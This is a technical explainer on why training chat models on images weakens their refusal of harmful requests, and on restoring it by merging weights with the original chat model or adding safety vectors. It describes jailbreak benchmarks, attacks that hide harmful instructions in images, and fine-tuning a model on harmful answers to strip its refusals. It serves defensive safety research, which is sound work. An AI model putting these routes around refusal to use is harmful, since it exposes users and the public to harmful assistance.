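# Restoring refusal in vision-language models by merging their weights with the original chat model

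## What happens to refusal when a chat model is trained on images?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers build many of them by taking a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, attaching a component that encodes pictures, and training the combination on questions about images. The resulting model can describe a photograph or read a chart, but it often refuses fewer harmful requests than the chat model did, even when a request includes no image. Further safety training can repair this, but it requires more data and computing time. Mixing the altered weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) with those of the original chat model requires less. Whether that should work depends on which weights visual training changes and what the model loses when they change.

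### Three parts and two training stages

The usual design has a vision encoder, a connector and a language backbone. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), a comparison of image encoders inside an otherwise fixed model, sets out how they fit together. The vision encoder turns a picture into a sequence of L vectors. The connector, a small network, maps each of these vectors to the size that the language model uses for text. The language backbone is the former chat model, which reads a written prompt as N vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). The system then joins the two sequences end to end:

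$$e_{\text{input}} = [\,e_{\text{img}}\,;\,e_{\text{prompt}}\,]$$

The backbone therefore receives L + N vectors, with the image represented as extra tokens at the front. It then generates its answer one token at a time, as it would after a text-only prompt.

Training commonly follows the recipe of LLaVA, an early and much-copied family of open vision-language models. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the LLaVA 1.5 recipe, which has two stages. The first, alignment, trained only the connector, on images paired with text, so the backbone's weights remained identical to the original chat model's. The second, visual instruction tuning, taught the model to answer questions about images. This stage changed the weights of both the connector and the backbone, while the vision encoder stayed frozen. The two stages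 together took about six hours on four H100 chips. Some earlier designs kept the backbone frozen throughout, which protected its language skills but hurt visual performance, so developers now usually train it too.

Visual instruction tuning changes the backbone's weights but not its architecture, so researchers can extract the backbone and run it as a text model. In the procedure described in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026), they rename the parameters to fit the text model's layout, keep the vision-language model's own input embeddings and output layer, and check that the extracted backbone gives the same outputs on a text-only probe. Comparing the backbone before and after tuning also requires its original weights, which are scarce. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) required models with both sets of weights and was limited to the Qwen-VL family, Mistral with its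 visual counterpart Pixtral, and LLaVA.

### How researchers measure refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during safety training, from examples of those requests and from human preferences about the answers. Comparable examples with images are harder to collect. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), this is why vision-language models typically inherit their safety from the language backbone and get little safety training of their own.

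The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful, so a lower rate is safer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Both measures are needed because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

Lee and colleagues gave each prompt and response to LLaMA-Guard 3 8B, a language model specialised in classifying content, which checks for 14 categories of harm. A response that fits none of them counts as safe, even if it is muddled or irrelevant, so the attack success rate is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate. The paper describes measuring over-refusal by keyword matching in the main text, but with a GPT-4 judge in the appendix.

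The same benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

| Benchmark | Input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | Text | Refusal of harmful requests across a wide range of topics |
| WildJailbreak | Text | Refusal of harmful requests disguised with tricks like those real users try |
| MM-SafetyBench | Text and image | Refusal when a related image accompanies or carries the harmful request |
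| FigStep | Text and image | Refusal when the harmful instruction appears as writing inside the image |
| SIUO | Text and image | Safety when text and image are each harmless but together invite a harmful answer ("safe inputs, unsafe output") |
| XSTest | Text | Over-refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process |
| MMBench | Text and image | Visual ability: four-way multiple choice over 20 skills |
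| MME | Text and image | Visual ability: two-way questions over 14 tasks of perception and reasoning |
| SEEDBench | Text and image | Visual ability: four-way multiple choice over 12 dimensions |

### The loss in LLaMA-2 Chat

Before merging two vision-language models to restore refusal, Lee and colleagues measured how much visual training weakened it. They started with LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a Meta chat model with extensive safety training. They screened the LLaVA training data with LLaMA-Guard 3 for text and a second detector for images, and removed every example that either one flagged. They then trained the model on the remaining data and tested it every 400 steps. Its attack success rate on text rose as training went on. They repeated the experiment with another chat model, Vicuna v1.5 7B.

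| Measure (%) | LLaMA-2 Chat, before | LLaMA-2 Chat, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, text only | 10.4 | 54.4 | 11.6 | 58.7 |
| Attack success, with images | – | 96.2 | – | 97.3 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 68.0 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 25.3 |

On text prompts, the LLaMA-2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak. Both text averages are so close to the WildJailbreak figures that this benchmark must account for nearly nine tenths of the weighting, so the 54.4% average mostly reflects disguised requests. Refusal also weakened on SorryBench, where harmful answers became four times as common, though the model still gave them to only about one in four requests.

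LLaMA-2 Chat cannot take images, so the image figure has no baseline from before image training. The figure is very bad, but we can't use it to measure how much harm the training did.

The experiment shows that refusal can erode without harmful training data. The same classifier cleaned the training text and later judged the answers, so any text it would have recognised as harmful was already gone. Training on ordinary questions and answers about pictures was enough to weaken refusal. The model's average over seven language benchmarks stayed at 51.4, so it had not simply become worse at everything. Individual scores moved slightly in both directions, including a 2.9-point gain on the trivia test TriviaQA and a 1.5-point drop on the arithmetic test GSM8K. This stable average may not hold for other models. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* examines six pairs of models because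 a backbone can lose some of its ability with text during visual training.

Some of the refusals that LLaMA-2 Chat lost were needless. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) puts the number of harmless prompts in XSTest at 250, so the fall from 68.0% to 19.6% means that the model went from refusing 170 of them to refusing 49. Moving such a model's weights back toward those of LLaMA-2 Chat would probably bring back some of these needless refusals.

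Visual training seems to do more than make an overcautious model less cautious. Vicuna refused far fewer harmless prompts than LLaMA-2 Chat before visual training, and that rate barely changed afterward, but its attack success rate on text rose by 47 points, slightly more than LLaMA-2 Chat's did.

Differences of a few percentage points should not count in these comparisons, because what appears to be the same fully tuned LLaMA-2 model has different results in two of the paper's experiments. In the main results, it has an attack success rate of 54.4% on text and an over-refusal rate of 19.6%. In an experiment on freezing some of the layers, those rates are 58.6% and 25.1%.

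Lee and colleagues also looked at where in the network the change occurs. They gave harmful questions to the original backbone and the tuned one, then measured the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and around 0.2 in the deeper layers. Earlier work on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising harmful requests. But the deeper layers changed even more, so similarity alone does not show that the change in layers 6 to 14 weakened refusal.

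### The image as a second cause

Changed weights only partly explain the very high rates of unsafe responses with images. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, kept the weights fixed and varied the input. Their main dataset, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 malicious written questions with harmless pictures that are not needed to answer them. LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose backbone is Vicuna, responded unsafely to 61.53% of the questions with the picture and 1.91% without it. With a blank image instead, the rate was still 56.87%. Liu and colleagues argue that any image shifts the hidden states away from the region in which the backbone learned to refuse.

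That 1.91% seems to conflict with the 58.7% that Lee and colleagues report for the text safety of a model built by the same recipe. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of request. The VLSafe questions are openly malicious, while WildJailbreak dominates Lee and colleagues' average. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues found unsafe rates of 12.73% for text and 21.52% with images, a much narrower gap. The two groups also used different judges. The "LLM backbone" in Liu and colleagues' comparison is the tuned model without the image. They did not test the original Vicuna, so their figures do not measure how visual training changed it.

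In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench in two versions, one in text alone and one split between text and image. Two commercial models both classified nearly all the pairs as having the same intent. Across four open vision-language models, the refusal rate fell by 31.61% on average from the text version to the image version, and LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the image versions. When the researchers artificially pushed the hidden states across the boundary at which the models refuse text, the models also refused image inputs, even harmless ones. They conclude that the models still have a working refusal mechanism but harmful images don't trigger it. If so, merging in the original chat model's weights may not be enough by itself to make a model refuse harmful images, and evaluations need to report safety separately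 for text and images.

### Newer models

LLaMA-2 Chat dates from 2023, and current models refuse far more. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of harmful written requests on their own and 98.1% when they came with a harmful image. For its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal dropped from 90.7% to 76.9% when the image was added. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reports a FigStep attack success rate of 2.8% to 3.8% for an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 97.6% for the tuned LLaMA-2 model of Lee and colleagues. The newer figure counts only responses with the maximum harm score, which makes the model look safer, but the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points.

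A likely reason is that these models get alignment training after they have learned to process images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that Qwen3-VL goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, part of which is aimed at human preferences.

The improvement is uneven and depends on whether the harmful content is in the text or the image. The figures above from Li and colleagues are for harmful written requests. When they instead paired a harmful picture with a neutral request for step-by-step instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89.2% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 57.8% and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking 10.4%. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, reports attack success rates of 20% to 36% for Qwen3-VL, depending on the type of image, somewhat better than the 23% to 47% for Qwen2.5-VL. Refusal rates also vary by task.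 In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL refused 78.0% of harmful requests phrased as questions but only 9.7% of those asking it to point something out in the image. Even with an explicit safety instruction in the prompt, the attack success rate for the reasoning model MiMo-VL-7B-RL rose from 2.0% on text to 21.0% on images in *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much the image contributes to refusal. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the written query. But Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that a blank image clearly shifted a model's willingness to refuse in 17 of 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Some newer models also refuse too many harmless questions when the image looks harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B refused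 2.0% of harmless questions asked in text alone, but 25.4% when they were paired with an unrelated harmful image.

None of these studies ran the same tests on the language model that Qwen3-VL was built from, so they show how safe the finished model is but not how much refusal its visual training removed. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports the closest thing to a before-and-after figure on a newer model. Further tuning only the language part of Qwen2-VL-7B on general-purpose data raised the share of harmful queries it did not refuse from 0.38% to 45.38%. That experiment started with a finished vision-language model, not a text-only one, but the increase is about as large as the one in LLaMA-2 Chat. The best released models may therefore need little refusal restored on plain text requests, but a team that tunes a backbone itself and adds no safety training afterwards should still expect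 a serious loss of refusal.

The tuned backbone and the original chat model have the same parameters with different values, so one can merge them without further training, either by averaging their weights or by adding to the tuned weights a difference that encodes safe behavior. Merging is meant to produce a model that refuses roughly as the chat model did and can still interpret images.

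## How does interpolating back toward the chat model work?

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of the two models, separately for each weight in the backbone. If θ_vis stands for the weights after visual instruction tuning and θ_chat for those of the original chat model, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{vis}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

The mixing weight α is the share of the merged weights that comes from the vision-tuned model. At α = 1 the backbone is unchanged from the vision-tuned model, and at α = 0 it is the original chat model. Dash, Nan and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Aya Vision* to build vision-language models that cover 23 languages. They wanted to recover lost language ability and did not evaluate refusal.

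### A smaller visual update

Multiplying out the second term and collecting the parts that contain α gives the same formula in another form:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{vis}} - \theta_{\text{chat}})$$

The difference in brackets is the visual task vector, the change that visual training made to each of the chat model's weights. Suppose one weight was 1.0 in the chat model and visual training raised it to 1.5. With α = 0.4, the first form gives 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2. The second form starts from 1.0 and adds 0.4 of the 0.5 change, which also gives 1.2. A weight that visual training did not change keeps its value for any α.

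The second form shows the method's main limitation, which is that it multiplies the whole visual update by one number. At α = 0.4, merging removes 60% of every change, whether that change weakened refusal, taught the model to read charts, or did both. Lee and colleagues found that visual training altered the hidden states much more in the deeper layers than in the earliest ones, but a single α scales the update equally in every layer. Merging is therefore useful only if lowering α restores refusal faster than it reduces visual ability.

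Merging back partly undoes the visual training and adds nothing new to the model. *VFA* (2026), a study of adding languages to vision-language models, starts with the original backbone and adds α times the visual update and 1 − α times the update of a text model fine-tuned on more languages. When the merge partner is the original chat model, the second update is zero and the expression reduces to the formula above.

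Merging with a single coefficient throughout the model can be too crude to restore a lost ability. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merged models trained to control robots with the vision-language models they were built from, because the robot models had lost much of their language ability. Three standard methods that use a single coefficient scored only 8.32 to 10.11 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference captions, and the paper concludes that uniform scaling cannot restore the link between language and images. Learning to move a robot arm probably changes a model more than learning to answer questions about pictures, so this may be a harder case than restoring refusal.

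### From two models to one

The first step is to find the exact version of the chat model that the backbone started from, because the difference between the backbone and any other version would include changes unrelated to vision. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) notes that Dash and colleagues started from their best text-only checkpoint, which made their setup suitable for merging.

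A script then matches the two models' parameters by name, checks that their shapes agree and mixes each pair. The chat model has no vision encoder or connector, so Dash and colleagues kept both unchanged from the vision-language model. After the merge, the connector feeds a backbone that differs from the one it last trained with. This is probably tolerable, because the connector learned to work with the original chat backbone in the first training stage, and merging moves the backbone back toward the original.

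The vocabulary needs separate treatment. Dash and colleagues, for example, use special tokens to mark where the image starts and ends. If such tokens are new, each adds a row to the input embeddings and usually one to the output layer, and the chat model has no matching rows. It makes sense to keep the new rows as trained and mix only the rows that both models share. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, left some of their models out of a merging test because the added tokens and gates had no pretrained counterparts. A new token can also take over a row that the chat model had reserved but never trained. This case is harder to notice because the names and shapes match, so the script will average a trained row with a meaningless one.

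The next step is to try a range of values for α. Each new value requires only arithmetic, and the merged model is as large and as fast as the unmerged one. Dash and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1 and chose 0.4 for both of their models. The two extremes help check the script. At α = 1 the outputs should be identical to the vision-language model's, and at α = 0 the answers to text prompts should match the chat model's. If they don't, the script has probably mismatched some parameters.

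Finally, the developer tests each candidate for text safety, image safety, over-refusal and visual ability, using the same prompt format every time because a change of format can distort the results. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the LLaMA-2 base model, which has had no safety training, and LLaMA-2 Chat. When they used the chat model's prompt format, the base model responded to some harmful requests by repeating the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's request), and the keyword detector counted this as refusal.

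### When the visual training used LoRA

Many developers do not train all the backbone's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W_{\text{vis}} = W_{\text{chat}} + s\,BA$$

Here s is a fixed scale. The term sBA is already the visual task vector for that matrix, so interpolation only has to turn it down:

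$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{chat}} + \alpha\,s\,BA$$

This avoids subtracting one full model from another. In standard LoRA, s is a setting, also named alpha, divided by the rank, which is the width of the thin matrices. Dash and colleagues trained one version of their model with a rank of 256 and a LoRA alpha of 512, so s was 2. Merging that model at a mixing weight of 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the LoRA alpha to 256. The mixing weight should multiply the product BA only once. A script that scales both B and A by 0.4 keeps 16% of the update. Any layers the developer trained in full alongside the adapter, such as new embeddings, still need the ordinary formula.

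LoRA may also make a model easier to merge because it limits how the weights can change. Dash and colleagues trained one model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning on the same data, then merged each with the original text model at α = 0.5. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of Pangea-7B, another multilingual vision-language model.

| Measure (%) | LoRA, merged | Full fine-tuning, merged |
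|---|---|---|
| Preferred on prompts with images | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Preferred on text prompts | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| Average accuracy on two visual benchmarks | 51.2 | 51.0 |

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference on image prompts to noise, and the 3.4-point advantage on text to the frozen backbone and LoRA's suitability for merging. But the comparison includes only merged models, so the LoRA version may have lost less language ability before merging.

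The closest safety work using LoRA with this formula is on text-only models. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues fine-tuned chat models from the LLaMA-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in every setting. They then merged each fine-tuned model with its original, using validation data to choose the mixing weight. Merging often brought the attack success rate close to the original model's while maintaining or improving performance on the new task. The tests used direct harmful requests without jailbreaks.

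### Where the method came from

Farn and colleagues describe their method as similar to WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), an earlier technique that was not aimed at preserving safety. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues developed it in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture "zero-shot", without any training on the categories in question, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, makes it more accurate on ImageNet but less reliable on unusual images such as sketches and photos of sculptures.

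Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average accuracy on five sets of shifted images from 73.4% to 68.6%. Weighting the two models equally (α = 0.5) gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted images, better than either original model on both measures. The researchers recommended α = 0.5 as a default when nothing is known about the task. They acknowledged that they tested only image classification.

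Onda and colleagues tried the same idea with birds. They fine-tuned a CLIP-type model to recognise 200 kinds of bird, then tested it on those and on 348 categories not in the training set. The scores below are for choosing the right name for a picture.

| Mixing weight α | Accuracy on trained birds (%) | Accuracy on held-out birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
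| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Going back halfway, to α = 0.5, raised accuracy on the held-out birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, less than one point below the pretrained model. Nearly all the damage to held-out accuracy therefore came between α = 0.5 and 1, while the gain on the trained birds was complete by 0.5. For merging to restore refusal in the same way, the second half of the visual update would have to do most of the damage to refusal and add little visual ability. A second model, trained on descriptions as well as names, showed a smaller recovery, from 76.0% to 82.0%. Each model was trained with only one random seed, and Onda and colleagues present the test as a sign that the damage can be reversible, not as a general result about the method.

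### Why an average of two networks can work

It is surprising that interpolating between two models' weights works at all. A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good networks won't necessarily produce another good one. For instance, two networks can store the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights position by position then blends unrelated features.

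Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when averaging fails. They took one randomly initialised image classifier, made two copies and trained each on the same data in a different random order. Then they computed the error of the networks along the straight line between the two results. Writing E for error and W₁ and W₂ for the two sets of weights, they define the error barrier as

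$$\max_{\alpha}\, E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

The barrier is the highest error on the line between two networks minus the average error at its ends. The networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero, which in practice meant below two percentage points. For all but the smallest network, the error in the middle of the line was as high as random guessing, even though both copies started from the same weights.

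The barrier disappeared when the copies also shared the beginning of their training. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, sharing the first 3% of training was enough. The larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%. Copies split after that point ended up in the same low-error region, even though they saw the data in different orders.

A pretrained model is far past that point. Wortsman and colleagues cite Neyshabur and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice and found low error all along the line between the two resulting models. WiSE-FT interpolates between a fine-tuned model and its own starting point, as does merging a vision-language model with its original chat model. Dash and colleagues give this as their reason for expecting the method to work on language backbones.

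When models handle different kinds of input, how well they merge depends heavily on the weights they started from. *An Empirical Study of Multimodal Model Merging* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2023) merged three networks into one, where the first handled images, the second text, and the third both together. When the text network started from different pretrained weights than the others, the average score for matching pictures with captions fell from 80.6 to 49.9, even after the researchers rearranged the weights to line up better. Starting all the networks from a model trained only on images worked better, but merging still lowered accuracy on questions about images from 75.1% to 70.9%. The merged model reached 73.6% when the networks spent the first half of the total training as one model that learned from images and text together. These scores came after further fine-tuning of the merged network,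 a step that merging back to a chat model does not include. However, the networks in the study had to do different jobs, which probably made them harder to merge than a backbone and its own earlier weights.

Unlike the original chat model, which never learned to use images, the zero-shot CLIP model could also already do the task being tested, which was classifying images. Wortsman and colleagues checked whether the merged model beat the weighted average of the two models' scores, a better standard than a flat line when the two models start with unequal abilities. In their tests, it did so at every value of α. A merge at α = 0.4 that recovers exactly 60% of the lost refusal and gives up 60% of the visual gain would only match that average.

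### Why low loss does not guarantee refusal

Models that share a starting point are usually connected, but not always. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found exceptions among text classifiers. All the classifiers started from the same version of BERT, an early language model, and those trained for the same task differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of a small final layer. Some pairs still had high barriers between them.

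Juneja and colleagues compared models that had been fine-tuned separately and found that they fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the lines between models in the same cluster and was higher between clusters. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied mainly on which words the sentences shared, while the other used rules about syntax. So models can perform similarly on ordinary test data and still behave differently on cases chosen to tell them apart. The study didn't compare a model with its own starting point, so it doesn't show that higher loss would separate a chat model from its vision-tuned version.

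Even a perfectly flat loss curve would be little evidence about refusal, because loss is averaged over a set of examples, and a model can have low loss on image questions or ordinary text while still answering harmful requests. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, the average language score held steady while the attack success rate rose by 44 points.

Refusal also seems to respond more abruptly to weight changes than general ability does. Peng and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models, including LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna, and tested them on 80 harmful requests. General ability declined gradually, while refusal stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then dropped abruptly. They call the safe region around the original weights a "safety basin". If visual training has moved the backbone out of this basin, lowering α could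 restore refusal quite suddenly when the weights re-enter it. A coarse sweep of α could miss that point, and a value that works for one model may leave another outside its basin.

The basins differ in size even among models that look equally safe. On the full set of 520 requests, all four unaltered models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less. But on the researchers' measure of how well safety survives random changes, LLaMA-2 Chat ranked second and Vicuna last. This ranking is of little use for predicting the effect of visual training, which raised both models' attack success rates on text by similar amounts in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

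One likely reason is that training moves weights in particular directions rather than at random. *AsFT* (2025) found that LLaMA-2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along the direction of its safety training, but quickly lost its safety along directions produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. We therefore can't tell from distance to the chat model's weights alone whether a merged model will refuse. The harmful directions in that study came from text, so it is unclear how far weights can move along a direction produced by visual training before the model becomes unsafe.

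Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts built for one model often stop working after a slight change to its weights. A merged model might therefore resist jailbreaks written for its chat model without having recovered any general tendency to refuse. The result for text is certain only at α = 0, because the backbone is then the chat model itself.

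## How do safety vectors and other merging schemes differ from interpolation?

Interpolation restores refusal only by undoing some of the visual training. A safety vector is the difference between two models' weights, meant to capture refusal and little else. Adding one could restore refusal without undoing the visual training. However, this requires a third set of weights, and it works only if the difference separates refusal from other abilities. Other merging schemes filter the weight changes before combining them.

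### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that one can often edit a model by adding or subtracting task vectors. The visual task vector is one example, and any other training yields a task vector τ in the same way. To apply it to a model with weights θ, one computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

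and chooses λ on held-out data. A positive λ adds the trained behavior and a negative one removes it.

To test addition, they fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks. Adding two of the resulting vectors to the original CLIP produced a single model that kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. To test subtraction, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Using a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction and not just its size.

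All these experiments combined models that share an architecture and a pretrained starting point, as merging back to the chat model does. Any text model fine-tuned from that chat model also meets both conditions.

### RESTA and the third checkpoint

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this arithmetic to refusal in text models. Their method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), adds a multiple γ of a safety vector to a model that fine-tuning has made less safe:

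$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}})$$

Safety vector methods treat the damage from fine-tuning as a step of some size k in the direction opposite to the safety vector. Adding the vector scaled by γ therefore leaves a deficit of k − γ. Nobody knows k in advance. If γ is too small, the model stays partly unsafe. If γ is too large, the model becomes more cautious than the original chat model and may refuse harmless requests.

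For a vision-language model, θ_tuned is the vision-tuned backbone and θ_aligned the original chat model. Interpolation fits the same pattern:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{vis}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{vis}})$$

The two formulas differ only in which model they subtract from the chat model. Interpolation subtracts the vision-tuned model, so the difference includes the reverse of everything the backbone learned about images. RESTA subtracts a model that has lost its refusals but never had any visual training, so the difference contains no visual learning. Interpolation has one advantage in that it ends at a known model, whereas increasing γ eventually produces weights that nobody has tested.

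Chat training teaches much more than refusal, so subtracting the original pretrained model, the obvious choice for the unaligned model, leaves a difference that contains other skills too. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) subtracted LLaMA-2's pretrained weights from those of LLaMA-2 Chat and added the difference to a LLaMA-2 base model further trained on Traditional Chinese text. The resulting model followed instructions in Chinese without further training. A GPT-4 judge gave its answers an average of 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for the same base model fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples. Its average toxicity score also fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. The difference therefore carried instruction following and conversation as well as caution.

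A vision-tuned backbone already contains the chat training, so adding this difference applies that training a second time. If c is the change from the pretrained model to the chat model and v is the visual task vector, then

$$\theta_{\text{vis}} + \gamma c = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1+\gamma)\,c + v$$

At γ = 0.5, the merged model has 1.5 times the chat training's effect on every weight, including those that control tone and answer format. Some of this extra effect could change its answers about images.

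Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the problem by making an unaligned copy of the chat model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removes much of its refusal but preserves its general helpfulness. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original chat model's leaves a vector that mostly encodes refusal. In effect, RESTA subtracts a task vector for answering harmful questions, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted one for toxic text. A developer can make the copy with little compute, but it is unsafe and has to be kept secure.

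They tested the vector with γ = 0.5 on five versions of LLaMA-2 Chat, fine-tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, programming and mathematics. The table gives attack success rates on text, averaged over the five versions.

| Attack success (%) | CATQA, LoRA | CATQA, full fine-tuning | HarmfulQA, LoRA | HarmfulQA, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
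| After fine-tuning | 33.6 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 10.6 |
| With safety vector added | 13.2 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

The 100 questions used to make the unaligned copy came from CATQA, a set of 550 that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote, so HarmfulQA is the better test. The vector also lowered the average rate on a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, from 53.6% to 27.4% after LoRA training, though the original model's rate was 10.2%. Task scores fell by a relative 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. The main experiments did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

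### An example with two coordinates

Suppose two numbers describe a model completely, the first for refusal and the second for visual ability. The original chat model is at (1, 0). Visual training moves it to (0.4, 1), which raises visual ability by 1 and lowers refusal by 0.6.

| Model | Refusal | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1 | 0 |
| Vision-tuned model | 0.4 | 1 |
| Interpolation at α = 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
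| Vision-tuned model + 0.6 × (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Vision-tuned model + 0.6 × (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.7 |

Interpolation recovers 0.36 of refusal but loses 0.6 of vision. A pure safety vector, (1, 0), restores refusal completely without losing any vision. A vector that overlaps with vision, such as (1, −0.5), also restores refusal completely but loses 0.3 of vision, which is still less vision lost per unit of refusal recovered than with interpolation. This advantage disappears when the overlap reaches about (1, −1.67), because that vector points in the same direction as the line back to the chat model, so adding it is the same as interpolating.

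The example only illustrates the geometry, because real models have billions of weights and their behavior does not change in proportion to them. But it does show the need to measure how much visual ability a safety vector removes for each unit of refusal it restores.

### How separable is refusal from other abilities?

According to the 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtraction can remove harmful behavior without degrading core language skills, but the experimental results are more mixed.

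Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different image tasks were usually close to orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions), and suggested that this was why they combined with so little interference. Vectors for related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs, were more similar. But two vectors with billions of entries will be nearly orthogonal unless something aligns them, and even orthogonal weight changes can interfere because the network is nonlinear. A low cosine similarity between a safety vector and a visual task vector would therefore be encouraging but weak evidence that the two can be combined with little interference.

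Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compared text models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. For LLaMA-2 7B, the losses before and after had a correlation of 0.992 on harmful content but 0.056 on the kind of data used for fine-tuning. They also compared how the loss curved when they moved the weights of LLaMA-3 8B in various directions. Fine-tuning changed this curvature by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. This fits RESTA's results, but the correlation would stay high even if fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by a similar amount, which is the kind of damage that matters here.

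*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) takes the opposite position. It cites earlier work in which researchers identified weights important for safety and froze them during fine-tuning, but freezing them was not enough to keep the models safe. Changes to other weights can evidently weaken refusal too, so correcting only a few "safety weights" may not repair all the damage.

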